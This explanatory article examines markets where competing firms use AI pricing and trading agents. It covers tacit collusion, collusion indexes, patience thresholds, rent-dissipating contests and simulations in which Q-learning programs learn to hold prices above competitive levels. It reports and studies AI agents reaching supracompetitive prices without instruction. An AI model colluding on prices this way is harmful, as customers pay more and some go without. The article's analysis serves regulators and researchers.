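# What Happens to Markets When Competing Firms All Use AI Agents

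## Three possible outcomes and how to tell them apart

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal for a firm or a customer and acts without a person approving each step, for example by setting prices or placing orders. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used simpler pricing software for decades, according to *AI and collusion* (2026), a briefing from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes how such programs forecast demand, estimate how a price would affect revenue or market share, allow for competitors' likely responses and then apply the best price almost at once. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made this software cheaper and let firms instruct it in ordinary words.

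Suppose four online shops sell similar electric kettles, and one hands its pricing and buying to an AI agent. Its costs fall, it reprices faster, and for a while it earns more than the others. Then the other three adopt agents too. No shop is ahead any longer, but the savings remain and must go somewhere.

The savings may go to customers. A shop whose costs have fallen can win business by charging a little less, its rivals have to follow, and prices drop about as far as costs did. Agents that shop for customers would also push prices down. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, that these agents can search more easily and have more information about products, which increases competition between sellers.

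The shops may instead keep the savings, and perhaps even raise prices. Each agent sees every rival's price within moments. If each shop expects the other three to answer a price cut immediately with their own, cutting looks pointless, and prices can stay high without any agreement.

The shops may instead spend the gains on trying to outpace one another, buying more computing power, fresher data and quicker repricing, with each shop's spending canceling the edge another has bought. This is wasteful escalation, in which rivals spend money to shift a prize among themselves without creating matching value. A well-documented example from financial markets is latency arbitrage, where traders pay for speed so they can trade on an out-of-date quote before its owner cancels it. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar possibility in negotiation. A firm can gain by giving its bargaining agent tougher preferences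 than a human negotiator would have, but if every firm does this, the agents may destroy part of the value they were bargaining over.

### Two meanings of "the rent is dissipated"

Economists use the word rent for profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in the market. When competition removes it, they often write that the rent "is dissipated", which can mean either that customers received it through lower prices or that the firms used it up competing for it. The owners end up with ordinary profits in both cases, but customers are much better off in the first.

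*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) describes the outcome in which firms burn the profit by competing for it. In one example, ten firms have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth a million dollars, so each is willing to spend 100,000 dollars trying. One firm wins, but together they have spent the whole million. In another example, with no single winner, a regulator holds air fares above the cost of flying. Airlines cannot compete on fares, so they compete on service until the cost of carrying a passenger rises to meet the fare. Passengers get better service, but it is worth less to them than it costs, since otherwise the airlines would have offered it without the price floor. Posner also describes a better outcome, in which nothing blocks entry and the firms chasing a monopoly add to output and bring the price down, leaving little monopoly profit to fight over.

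How much of a rent rivals spend competing for it depends on how the contest picks its winner. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) analyzes contests in which the largest outlay wins and nobody gets their money back. On average, the contenders together spend exactly the value of the prize, whether there are two of them or twenty. With two, each picks a sum at random between zero and the full prize, because a rival could slightly outbid any predictable sum, and each spends half the prize on average. Total spending is less than the value of the prize if contenders dislike risk or if entry requires a minimum outlay.

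A race between AI agents need not use up the full value of the prize. Rivals spend less when the biggest spender isn't certain to win. If each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, and every unit of effort costs the same, N equal rivals together spend (N − 1)/N of the prize's value, according to a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026). That is half with two rivals and three quarters with four. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that contests over many rounds can also use up less than the full value, because a contender that falls behind gets discouraged and eases off.

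### Prices, agreements and kinds of agent

In price competition, each seller sets its own price and customers move toward the better offer. The competitive price, which economists call the one-round Nash price, is the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that this price equals the cost of one more unit when the goods are identical and is higher when they differ, since some customers will pay extra for the version they prefer. The monopoly price maximizes the joint profit of all firms in the market. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive.

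A cartel reaches high prices by agreement, whether or not it uses software. In a 2016 case, the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Tacit collusion produces similar prices without agreement or communication. Each firm keeps its prices high because of how it expects the others to react to a cut. American law treats the two differently. The US Supreme Court's 1993 opinion in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". *Antitrust 101 Tacit Collusion*, a guide from the law firm Winston & Strawn, quotes this passage in explaining that a violation requires further evidence of an agreement.

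High prices alone do not prove tacit collusion either. Software can get stuck at a high price because it has not tried enough lower ones, and Hadfield and Koh report this explanation for some of the simulation results. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to check whether other sellers punish a seller that cuts its price, and whether prices then climb back. Bichler and colleagues describe their own results as "supracompetitive prices" rather than "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law.

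Two kinds of pricing agent appear in most of the research. A learning algorithm uses a fixed rule to adjust its prices based on the profits it earns. Q-learning, the most common kind in this field, keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price and updates it after every round. A language-model pricing agent is a large language model that a firm instructs in words to maximize profit and repeatedly prompts for a price. It has no built-in formula for turning past profits into the next price. Its behavior depends on the model, the instructions, and the record of past rounds it is given.

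### A market with four sellers

The worked example comes from Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an experiment with language-model pricing agents. Four firms sell similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1.00 to supply. The share of customers who buy from firm *i* is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}}$$

where *p* is a price, 2 stands for the quality of every product, and 0.25 measures how strongly customers prefer one product to another at equal prices. The 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. A firm's profit is its margin over cost multiplied by its share.

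At this market's competitive price of 1.33, each of the four firms sells to about a quarter of the customers and earns 0.08 per round. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each firm earns 0.20, but the share of customers who buy nothing rises from under 2 percent to 24 percent. By the standard measure, consumer surplus (the value customers get beyond what they pay) is 0.66 per round lower at the monopoly price. The firms together gain 0.48 of that, and the remaining 0.18 is lost because some purchases no longer take place.

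Holding the price at 2.05 is hard because a firm can earn more in a single round by cutting it. By Lee's figures, if one firm cuts to 1.50 while the other three stay put, its profit for the round rises from 0.20 to 0.34, and each of the others earns 0.08. But if the rivals respond by dropping to the competitive price, the firm that cut first earns 0.08 a round instead of 0.20, and two such rounds more than cancel its gain of 0.14. Tacit collusion depends on this later loss, so it works only if a firm expects its rivals to respond and cares about later rounds.

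The same formula shows roughly who benefits from a cost saving. If AI agents lower every firm's unit cost from 1.00 to 0.90, the competitive price falls from 1.33 to 1.23, so customers get almost all of the saving. The monopoly price falls only from 2.05 to 2.03.

### The collusion index

To compare markets, researchers place average profit on a scale that runs from competitive to monopoly profit:

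$$\text{collusion index} = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

If all four firms charge 1.75, each earns 0.17, and the index is (0.17 − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.75. The firms have captured three quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could get. The table shows the same calculation for other prices, with all four firms charging the same price in each case.

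| Price | Profit per firm | Collusion index | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competitive) | 0.08 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 1.75 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.20 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 2.71 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3.00 | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.02 |

The last two rows show that a low index means competition only if the price is also low. Profit rises with price up to the monopoly price, but above that, so many customers leave that profit falls. At a price of 2.71, the firms earn what they would under competition and the index is back at zero, but customers have lost nearly all the benefit they would get from competition. At 3.00, some 93 percent of them buy nothing. In Lee's markets where all four firms ran the same small GPT model, the index averaged −0.15 while the price averaged 2.62, well above the monopoly price.

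Some studies avoid this problem by using price instead of profit in the formula. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) does this for a market with two sellers, where the monopoly price is about 1.93. The price index keeps rising past 1 as prices go above the monopoly level. But the two indexes are not interchangeable. When four firms each charge 1.75, the profit index is 0.75 and the price index is 0.58, so readers comparing two papers need to check which index each one uses.

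Neither version is enough by itself to detect a race. Suppose the four firms hold the price at the full monopoly level of 2.05, and each spends its extra 0.12 per round on outpacing the others. If the accounts leave out the racing costs, the index is 1 and the market looks like a successful cartel. If the accounts include those costs, each firm keeps 0.08, the index is 0, and the market looks competitive. Posner's airlines fit the second case, with normal profits and high fares. Telling the three outcomes apart requires knowing the price, the profit, and what the firms spend on getting ahead of one another.

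### When an equilibrium is benign

An equilibrium is a state in which no firm gains by changing its behavior alone. For it to be benign for everyone else, prices should be near the competitive price, firms should spend little on wasteful escalation, and the state should last. The competitive price used as the benchmark should exclude the cost of escalation. Otherwise, a market with high prices could meet the first condition just because escalation had raised firms' costs to the level of those prices.

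Stability is the weakest of these conditions, because a bad state can last too. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model investors who use similar AI systems to find profitable trades. Once all of them do, their trades compete away the opportunities, and the net gain from AI is zero while spending on it stays high. Any one investor who stopped using AI would fall behind, so nobody stops. This equilibrium lasts as long as no shock hits the market, but it leaves the market more exposed to sudden crashes because so many investors trade on the same signals. The result is theoretical, and Meng and Chen tested it on simulated data.

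A market may also never settle. None of the 20 all-GPT markets in Lee's experiment reached a steady price within 200 rounds. Bichler and colleagues observed a more regular pattern between two language-model agents with different set-ups. One posts a high price, the other learns to sell just below it, and the first then briefly cuts its price to win customers back before raising it again. Both prices can stay above cost throughout. An average price or index may not match any actual round in such a market, so the evidence has to include how prices moved over time.

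## What economic theory predicts

Economic theory allows all three outcomes. The outcome in a given model depends on how far ahead the sellers look, how much they see of one another's prices, and whether they compete for customers or for a prize of fixed size.

In the simplest model, called Bertrand competition, sellers of identical goods set their prices once. If two shops can each supply a kettle for 20 dollars and one charges 30, the other can charge 29.99 and take every customer. The same incentive exists at any price above 20, so the price falls to cost even with only two sellers. If both shops' costs fall by the same amount, customers get the whole saving. But real shops compete day after day, so a seller thinking of cutting its price has to consider how the others will respond.

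### How a threat can keep prices high

Suppose each seller in the four-seller market charges the monopoly price of 2.05 until any seller charges less, and then charges the competitive price of 1.33 in every later round. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. The threat of low prices is believable because once the others are charging 1.33, no seller can do better by charging a different price.

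Whether the rule holds depends on patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, δ. This is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next round. A seller with a δ of 0 cares only about the current round, and a seller with a δ close to 1 cares almost as much about the next one. Let H be a seller's profit per round when everyone keeps the high price, U its profit in the round when it undercuts the others, and C its competitive profit. Keeping to the high price forever is worth H + δH + δ²H + …, which adds up to H/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth U now and C in every later round, or U + δC/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

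$$\delta \ge \frac{U - H}{U - C}$$

The numerator is the one-time gain from undercutting. In the four-seller market, a cut to 1.50 earns 0.34, so the threshold is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. A seller can do slightly better by cutting to about 1.60, which earns 0.35 and raises the threshold to about 0.56. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for two sellers who can choose only between the high price and the competitive price. In the four-seller market, that restriction would give a threshold of 0.36, making collusion look easier than it is, because it leaves out the most profitable cuts.

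A firm whose rivals respond within a day easily exceeds even the 0.56 threshold, because at an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar of profit tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 cents today.

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to other prices. If sellers are patient enough, they can sustain any price that earns each of them more than the competitive profit. Sustaining a price of 1.75 in the four-seller market requires a δ of only 0.37. Sellers with a δ above 0.95 could sustain 2.62, the average price in Lee's all-GPT markets, although all of them would earn more at 2.05. Charging 1.33 in every round is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the sellers are.

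The theorem therefore identifies prices that can last but does not predict which of them sellers will reach. Bichler and colleagues call it "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Farrell similarly points out in *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects* that economists using the standard theory assume the firms already share an understanding about the price, and then ask whether the firms will stick to it. Four AI agents that have never communicated would first have to arrive at a price of 2.05 and a shared expectation of what happens after one of them cuts its price.

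The threshold may still help to predict behavior. In theory, it makes no difference how far sellers exceed the threshold. But in Bruttel's experiments with two-seller markets, collusion was less likely when the threshold was higher.

### Sellers that learn from past profits

The sellers in the folk theorem plan ahead. Many learning algorithms do not, and simply charge more often the prices that have earned well. Computer scientists judge such algorithms by their regret, which is a number calculated after the fact. Take the record of what rivals charged, find the single price that would have earned the most against that record, and subtract what the seller actually earned. Over *n* rounds, average regret is

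$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t(p) - \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t(p_t)\right]$$

where *u* is the profit a price would have earned in round *t* and *p* with the subscript *t* is the price the seller charged. A no-regret algorithm brings this average down to zero over time, whatever the rivals do.

Swap regret is a stricter test. A seller has no swap regret if, for each price it charged, no other single price would have earned more over the rounds in which it charged that price. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a seller that varies its price reveals that it knows something about when to charge each one, and that a seller with no swap regret has made full use of that knowledge.

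An example shows why the difference matters. Two sellers of the same product have no costs, one customer arrives each round, and equal prices split the sale. Over four rounds both sellers charge 1, 1, 2 and 4, so each earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 4. Neither seller has any regret, because no single price would have earned more. A price of 0.99 wins all four rounds and earns 3.96, 1.99 wins two rounds and earns 3.98, and 3.99 wins one round and earns 3.99. Yet competition would have pushed the price close to zero. Both sellers do have high swap regret, because each could have raised its earnings in the last round from 2 to 3.99 by charging 3.99 instead of 4.

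Two sellers without swap regret cannot stay at such prices. Whenever a seller charges the highest price that either of them charges regularly, the rival's price is the same or lower, so the seller gets at most half the sale. Some lower price would have earned more in those rounds, and a seller with no swap regret would already have switched to it. So neither seller can keep charging the highest price, and the same reasoning applies to the next highest, and so on down. Bichler and colleagues report that when the goods are identical, each seller's average profit is at most the margin from a single price step above cost.

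Many algorithms without this stronger guarantee also end up competing. Bichler and colleagues simulated markets for all 28 pairings of seven standard learning methods, and 25 of the markets were in the competitive region after ten million rounds. The clearest exception was UCB, which stayed near the highest allowed price when it faced a copy of itself. UCB works well when each price's profits come from a fixed distribution, as Hartline notes, but that distribution shifts when a rival is also changing its prices.

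Prices can take a long time to fall to competitive levels. The typical market took about 600,000 rounds to settle when both algorithms learned only from their own profits, but no more than 10,000 when both could work out what every other price would have earned. At one price change a minute, that is about fourteen months compared with a week, and customers pay the higher prices until the market settles.

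### High prices without threats

Learning does not guarantee low prices if only one seller learns. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market in which one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other draws its price from the same distribution every round, whatever the learner does. Costs are zero, the customer always buys from the cheaper seller, and the monopoly price is 1, the highest price possible.

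Suppose the seller that does not respond picks its price at random between 0 and 1, with every price equally likely. A learner charging *p* wins the sale with probability 1 − *p*, so it earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at 0.5. The learner settles there and earns an average of 0.25 a round. The other seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns an average of 0.125. Customers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

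A better choice of distribution pushes prices much higher. With 100 possible prices, the most profitable distribution makes every price from 0.36 to 0.98 equally good for the learner, except that 0.98 is very slightly better. The learner then charges 0.98 and makes the sale in a little over a third of the rounds, while the other seller charges less and makes the sale in the rest. Each seller earns about 0.36 a round, and customers pay about 0.73 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed these figures numerically. They also proved more generally that if the other seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price and both sellers share in the profits.

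This case is a problem for the usual test of tacit collusion, which checks whether sellers punish price cuts. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses that test to distinguish collusion from a failure to optimize. Here one seller never reacts to anything, so it cannot punish. But if the learner has no swap regret, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching algorithms, so neither is failing to optimize.

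Hartline and two coauthors reply in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) that prices cannot stay high if both sellers have vanishing swap regret. In the example, the seller that does not respond has high swap regret. When it charges 0.40 against a rival at 0.98, it could have made the same sale at 0.97. An audit of both sellers would therefore flag it, but would not reveal why it priced that way. Hartline points out that a seller deliberately leading others toward high prices can look exactly like one that posts a high price out of ignorance.

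### Contests for a fixed prize

The models so far leave out what firms spend on getting ahead. The formula given earlier, for contests in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, follows from a short calculation. Suppose *n* firms compete for a prize worth *V*, such as the profit from being the shop that buying agents list first. If firm *i* spends *x* and all the firms together spend *X*, its expected profit is

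$$V\frac{x_i}{X} - x_i$$

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. A firm keeps adding money until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when V(X − x)/X² = 1. Identical firms each spend X/n. Substituting that gives

$$X = V\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

When two firms compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25, for a total of 50, and expects a net gain of 25. When ten firms compete, each spends 9, for a total of 90, and expects a net gain of only 1. If two firms both spent almost nothing, each would expect a net gain of close to 50, but either could then almost certainly win by spending a little more.

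Cheaper technology does not reduce this waste. If the price of computing power halves for everyone, each firm buys twice as much, so total spending and each firm's chance of winning stay the same. A smaller prize would reduce the waste, as would a contest in which spending has less influence on who wins. The model of stale quotes and speed investment, covered later with financial trading, describes a race of this kind.

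### The Red Queen model of AI adoption

In Meng and Chen's model, each investment firm chooses between an AI strategy and a human one. Firms pay different amounts to adopt AI, and their managers risk their reputations if they depart from what the rest of the industry is doing. AI predicts prices more accurately, but its advantage shrinks as more firms adopt it. With the parameters Meng and Chen chose, a new trading pattern loses half its profit in about 18 months when 70 percent of firms use AI, compared with 58 months when none do. Once all firms use AI, they gain nothing on balance. Meng and Chen call this a Red Queen equilibrium, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

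Meng and Chen conclude that AI users as a whole have zero net gain. This result comes partly from their definition of equilibrium, in which AI's trading profits just cover its cost for the marginal firm, the one indifferent between the two strategies. But costs differ, so a firm with the same trading profits and a lower cost would still have a net gain.

The result also relies heavily on managers' concern for their reputations. A firm that cared only about profit would be indifferent between AI and human analysis when AI earned as much after costs, so AI would still earn something if human analysis did. In the model, managers' fear of standing out makes up for AI's lower profit, and Meng and Chen show that the equilibrium exists only if this fear is strong enough.

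In the model, firms invest too much in AI because of the same fear and because no single firm bears the added risk of a market crash. The excess disappears in the formula if both causes are absent. The model can also have a second stable state, with less AI and more varied strategies, so the race is not the only possible outcome.

Meng and Chen argue that firms cannot escape wasteful competition by being different, because they draw on the same data, managers prefer proven methods, and rivals quickly copy anything new. This argument is more plausible for investors reading the same market prices than for shops with private sales records. But the Tullock contest produces waste even without these assumptions, as long as the prize goes to whoever is ahead.

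### What the evidence has to measure

These models give researchers a few quantities to look for in markets with AI agents. One is how much weight the pricing software gives to future profits. The software may maximize only today's profits even if the firm cares about next year's. Another is how long the market is expected to last, because future punishment for undercutting does little to deter a seller that may be gone by then. According to *Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015), two sellers of identical goods cannot collude if the market has a 50 percent chance of ending after each round.

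Visibility matters because sellers can punish only the price cuts they notice. In the four-seller market, the patience threshold is 0.56 if rivals are certain to notice a cut, 0.72 if they have a 50% chance of noticing it, and 0.93 if they have a 10% chance. Keppo and colleagues' model includes this effect and also lets sellers differ in patience and access to data. But some learning algorithms can use visible prices to work out what other prices would have earned, and so reach competition sooner. Evidence that agents can see one another's prices is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they use those prices.

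The threshold also depends on the number of sellers. When *N* sellers offer identical goods, one that undercuts slightly takes the entire monopoly profit instead of 1/*N* of it, then earns nothing under competition, so the threshold is (*N* − 1)/*N*. With differentiated products the threshold is lower, because undercutting wins fewer customers and competition still leaves some profit. For the differentiated case, the table uses the demand formula from the four-seller market.

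| Number of sellers | Patience threshold, identical products | Patience threshold, differentiated products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

More sellers make high prices harder to sustain, but they also make a race between firms more wasteful. In the Tullock contest, total spending rose from 50 to 90 when the number of firms rose from two to ten. New firms could therefore end tacit collusion in a market and still bring customers little benefit, if they spent their money on outpacing one another.

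Whether that happens depends on what the spending buys. Software that cuts a shop's storage costs is worth the same to the shop whether or not its rivals have it, so the reward is for absolute performance. If the software instead lets the shop reprice a millisecond before a rival, it is valuable only while the rival is slower, and the reward is for relative performance. Suppose an AI system brings 100 in profit, 80 from lower costs and 20 from being ahead of one competitor. The two firms would compete only for the 20, spending 10 between them to try to win it. If the whole 100 came from being ahead, they would spend 50.

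## Simulations with learning algorithms

Theory describes prices that could last. To find out which prices pricing programs reach, economists let the programs compete in simulated markets for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Because sellers in these simulations can change only their prices, the results can help show whether firms or customers keep the gains from automation, but not whether firms would spend those gains on a race against each other.

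### How Q-learning works

Suppose the kettle market has only two shops, A and B, and both use Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues simulated such a market using the demand formula from the four-seller example. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

A state is the information the program uses to set a price, which here is the pair of prices the shops charged in the previous round. An action is a price from a fixed list of 15 between 1.43 and 1.97. That makes 225 states with 15 actions in each, so A's program keeps a table of 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging a certain price in a certain state and then pricing as well as possible afterward.

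In most rounds the program finds the row for the current state and charges the price with the highest entry. It then observes its profit and the new pair of prices, and revises the entry it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here *s* is the state, *p* the price charged, π the profit, *s′* the next state, and δ the discount factor, which Calvano and colleagues set at 0.95. The expression in square brackets is a new estimate, equal to this round's profit plus the discounted value of the highest entry in the row for *s′*. The learning rate, α, determines how far the old entry moves toward the new estimate.

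Suppose both shops charge 1.93 and A earns 0.34. The old entry is 5.60, the best entry in the next row is 5.80, and α is 0.15. The new estimate is 0.34 + 0.95 × 5.80 = 5.85, so the entry rises to 0.85 × 5.60 + 0.15 × 5.85 = 5.64. The other 3,374 entries don't change.

The next row lets a program learn about retaliation. If B tends to answer a price cut with its own, the state after a cut is poor for A, so A's entry for cutting falls, even though nobody has programmed either shop to punish the other.

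A program that always chose the highest entry would never test its other estimates, so it explores by sometimes picking a price at random. In these simulations, the probability of a random price in round *t* is $e^{-\beta t}$, which starts at 1 and falls toward zero. At the setting Calvano and colleagues used for their detailed tests, the probability is still 67 percent after 100,000 rounds and about 2 percent after a million. Under certain conditions, a single Q-learning program in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy, but this isn't guaranteed when two programs learn at once, because each program's best price depends on the other's behavior, which keeps changing.

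### The prices that Q-learning sellers reach

Calvano and colleagues simulated 1,000 markets for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. They treated a market as settled once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all the markets settled, and those at the middle setting took an average of 850,000 rounds. The collusion index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the combination.

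| Sellers | Entries in each seller's table | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 0.85 |
| 3 | about 50,000 | 0.64 |
| 4 | over 750,000 | 0.56 |

The index falls as sellers are added, as theory predicts, but part of the fall occurs because the algorithms have more to learn. Adding sellers enlarges the table each algorithm must fill, which takes more exploration. When Calvano and colleagues allowed more exploration, the index with three sellers rose to about 0.75.

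The programs priced high only under some conditions. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, profits were close to the competitive level. The index was also only 0.16 when they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just below the minimum of 0.39 for a grim trigger to work with two sellers. Up to 0.12 of that could arise because the list of available prices did not include the exact competitive price.

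To see what was holding prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until a market had settled and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller kept using its learned strategy. It typically responded by cutting its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

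After a small forced price cut, both sellers cut their prices even further in the next round before raising them back. This would be unlikely if prices were just drifting back to a resting point. The programs also never learned the grim trigger strategy from the theory. Under that strategy, a random price cut during exploration would soon have trapped them at low prices, so the strategies that survived were ones that could recover from a cut.

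In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) had the sellers take turns setting prices, reasoning that competing programs are unlikely to change prices at exactly the same moment. Two sellers of identical goods chose from seven prices, and each saw only its rival's current price. In 667 of 1,000 runs, they reached high prices from which neither could gain by changing its strategy, including 241 runs in which they reached the monopoly price. With 25 prices, the sellers usually went into a cycle instead, undercutting each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price. These cycles were generally not equilibria, but they kept average profits above Klein's competitive benchmark.

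### Learned punishment or a learning error?

A later paper by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), calls collusion genuine if it rests on rewards and punishments, and spurious otherwise. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes spurious collusion as the programs' failure to find a profitable price cut. Customers pay the same either way, but spurious high prices should disappear when firms buy better software, while genuinely collusive ones might not.

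In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated battery operators that buy electricity, store it and sell it later. The programs quickly reached what looked like collusion, and Abada and Lambin argue that such outcomes may result from poor exploration. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) tested this explanation by making the programs explore more thoroughly, and the programs became more competitive. If the explanation is right, more sophisticated software might lower prices.

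Banchio and Mantegazza trace the problem to errors the programs share, which Abada and colleagues describe as a "cooperation bias". Suppose both shops are charging a low price. Each program keeps revising its estimate for that price downward, while its estimate for the high price, which it rarely tries, stays out of date. Eventually the low price's estimate falls below the high price's in both programs at about the same time, and they switch together. Because they switched together, the high price earns well, which seems to confirm the estimate, even though neither program has learned anything about punishment.

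Asker, Fershtman and Pakes attribute the high prices to the rule that revises only the entry for the price just charged. They compared it with a rule that also revises the entries for untried prices, using what each would have earned against the rival's actual price. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), a detailed critique of the Calvano simulations, reports that this change led to competitive prices. But the second rule requires the shop to know how many kettles it would have sold at prices it did not charge. A shop with a good demand model can estimate that, but a program that starts with no knowledge of the market cannot.

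Calvano and colleagues accept part of the criticism in their 2023 paper. Reinforcement-learning programs do sometimes settle on high prices in markets where collusion is impossible by design, depending on how, and how much, they explore. But the earlier test without memory is evidence that learning errors are not the whole explanation. If they alone had produced the index of 0.85, the same programs should still have earned well above competitive profits when they could not remember past prices.

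The disagreement about exploration is partly about two different kinds: exploration that eventually stops and exploration that never does. Den Boer and colleagues studied a smaller version of the market with only two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price. When exploration faded within a few hundred rounds, 1 percent of runs ended in an equilibrium with rewards and punishments. When it faded a hundred times more slowly, 46 percent did. So a long period of exploration that eventually stops makes collusion more likely. Exploration that never stops has the opposite effect, because a seller cannot rely on a rival that keeps changing its price at random. If both sellers chose at random in more than about half of all rounds, no collusive equilibrium existed in this market.

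### What the forced price cut can prove

Den Boer and colleagues checked what the programs had learned in the two-price market, which is small enough to list every possible strategy. Only two kinds of equilibrium involved punishment. One was the grim trigger. The other was win-stay, lose-shift, in which each seller charges the high price after any round in which the two prices matched and the low price otherwise. At their main setting, about 43 percent of runs ended in one of these two, 4 percent ended with both sellers always charging the low price, and 53 percent were not in equilibrium. Yet both sellers were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, so a good share of the high prices had some cause other than these two equilibria.

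Den Boer and colleagues also constructed an example that passes the forced-cut test without being a collusive equilibrium. Suppose both sellers charge the low price after any round in which only A charged it, and the high price after every other round. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, and A loses money, just as it would if B were punishing it. But B could undercut in every round without A responding, and would earn 0.37 a round instead of 0.34, so B is making a mistake by keeping its price high.

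The example shows that the price pattern is not enough by itself. Forcing B to cut its price as well would expose this particular pair, but Calvano and colleagues had a second check. They calculated the best possible response to each program's final strategy and found that in about half of the markets, each program was already playing the best response to the other. The collusion index in those markets was 0.85, the same as in the rest. Holding such a high price can be a seller's best choice only because of how the rival would react to a cut, so a learning error is not a convincing explanation in these markets. In the other half, the programs came close to the best response, giving up well under 1 percent of their profit on average, which leaves more room for dispute.

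A different objection is that no firm would choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues matched it against Exp3, a standard algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its regret. They measured discounted profit from the first round onward, on the same scale as the collusion index, with a discount factor of 0.9999. Two Q-learning sellers each scored 0.49. When one switched to Exp3, it scored 0.62 and its rival fell to 0.26. When both switched, each scored 0.37. The choice of software is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, but both earn less if both switch.

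The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that the simulations assume much of the coordination they are meant to explain. The sellers start at the same moment, with the same algorithm, settings and price list. Rivals might need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange all this, and such agreements are already illegal. But the argument is weaker if many firms buy the same product from one supplier, since they could end up with matching software without talking.

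*Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) found that whether simple learning algorithms appear to collude depends heavily on which one the sellers use. Most pairings in Bichler and colleagues' tournament reached competitive prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in pricing. The simulations show that software can learn to collude without being told to, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens.

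### Simulated traders

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) applied the same kind of learning to a financial market. Their model extends a standard one by Albert Kyle. A few speculators have private information about what an asset is worth, while others, called noise traders, trade for unrelated reasons. Heavy buying pushes the price up, so a speculator who buys too much reduces its own profit.

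In this market, speculators collude by trading less than they would if they competed. Suppose a share is worth 10 dollars more than its current price, and every thousand shares bought raises the price by 1 dollar. Two competing speculators would each buy about 3,300 shares and make about 11,100 dollars. If each bought only 2,500, each would make 12,500 dollars, and the price would rise by 5 dollars instead of 6.67, leaving it further from the share's true value. As with kettles, either speculator could make more by breaking the arrangement. One who bought 3,750 shares while the other bought 2,500 would make about 14,100 dollars.

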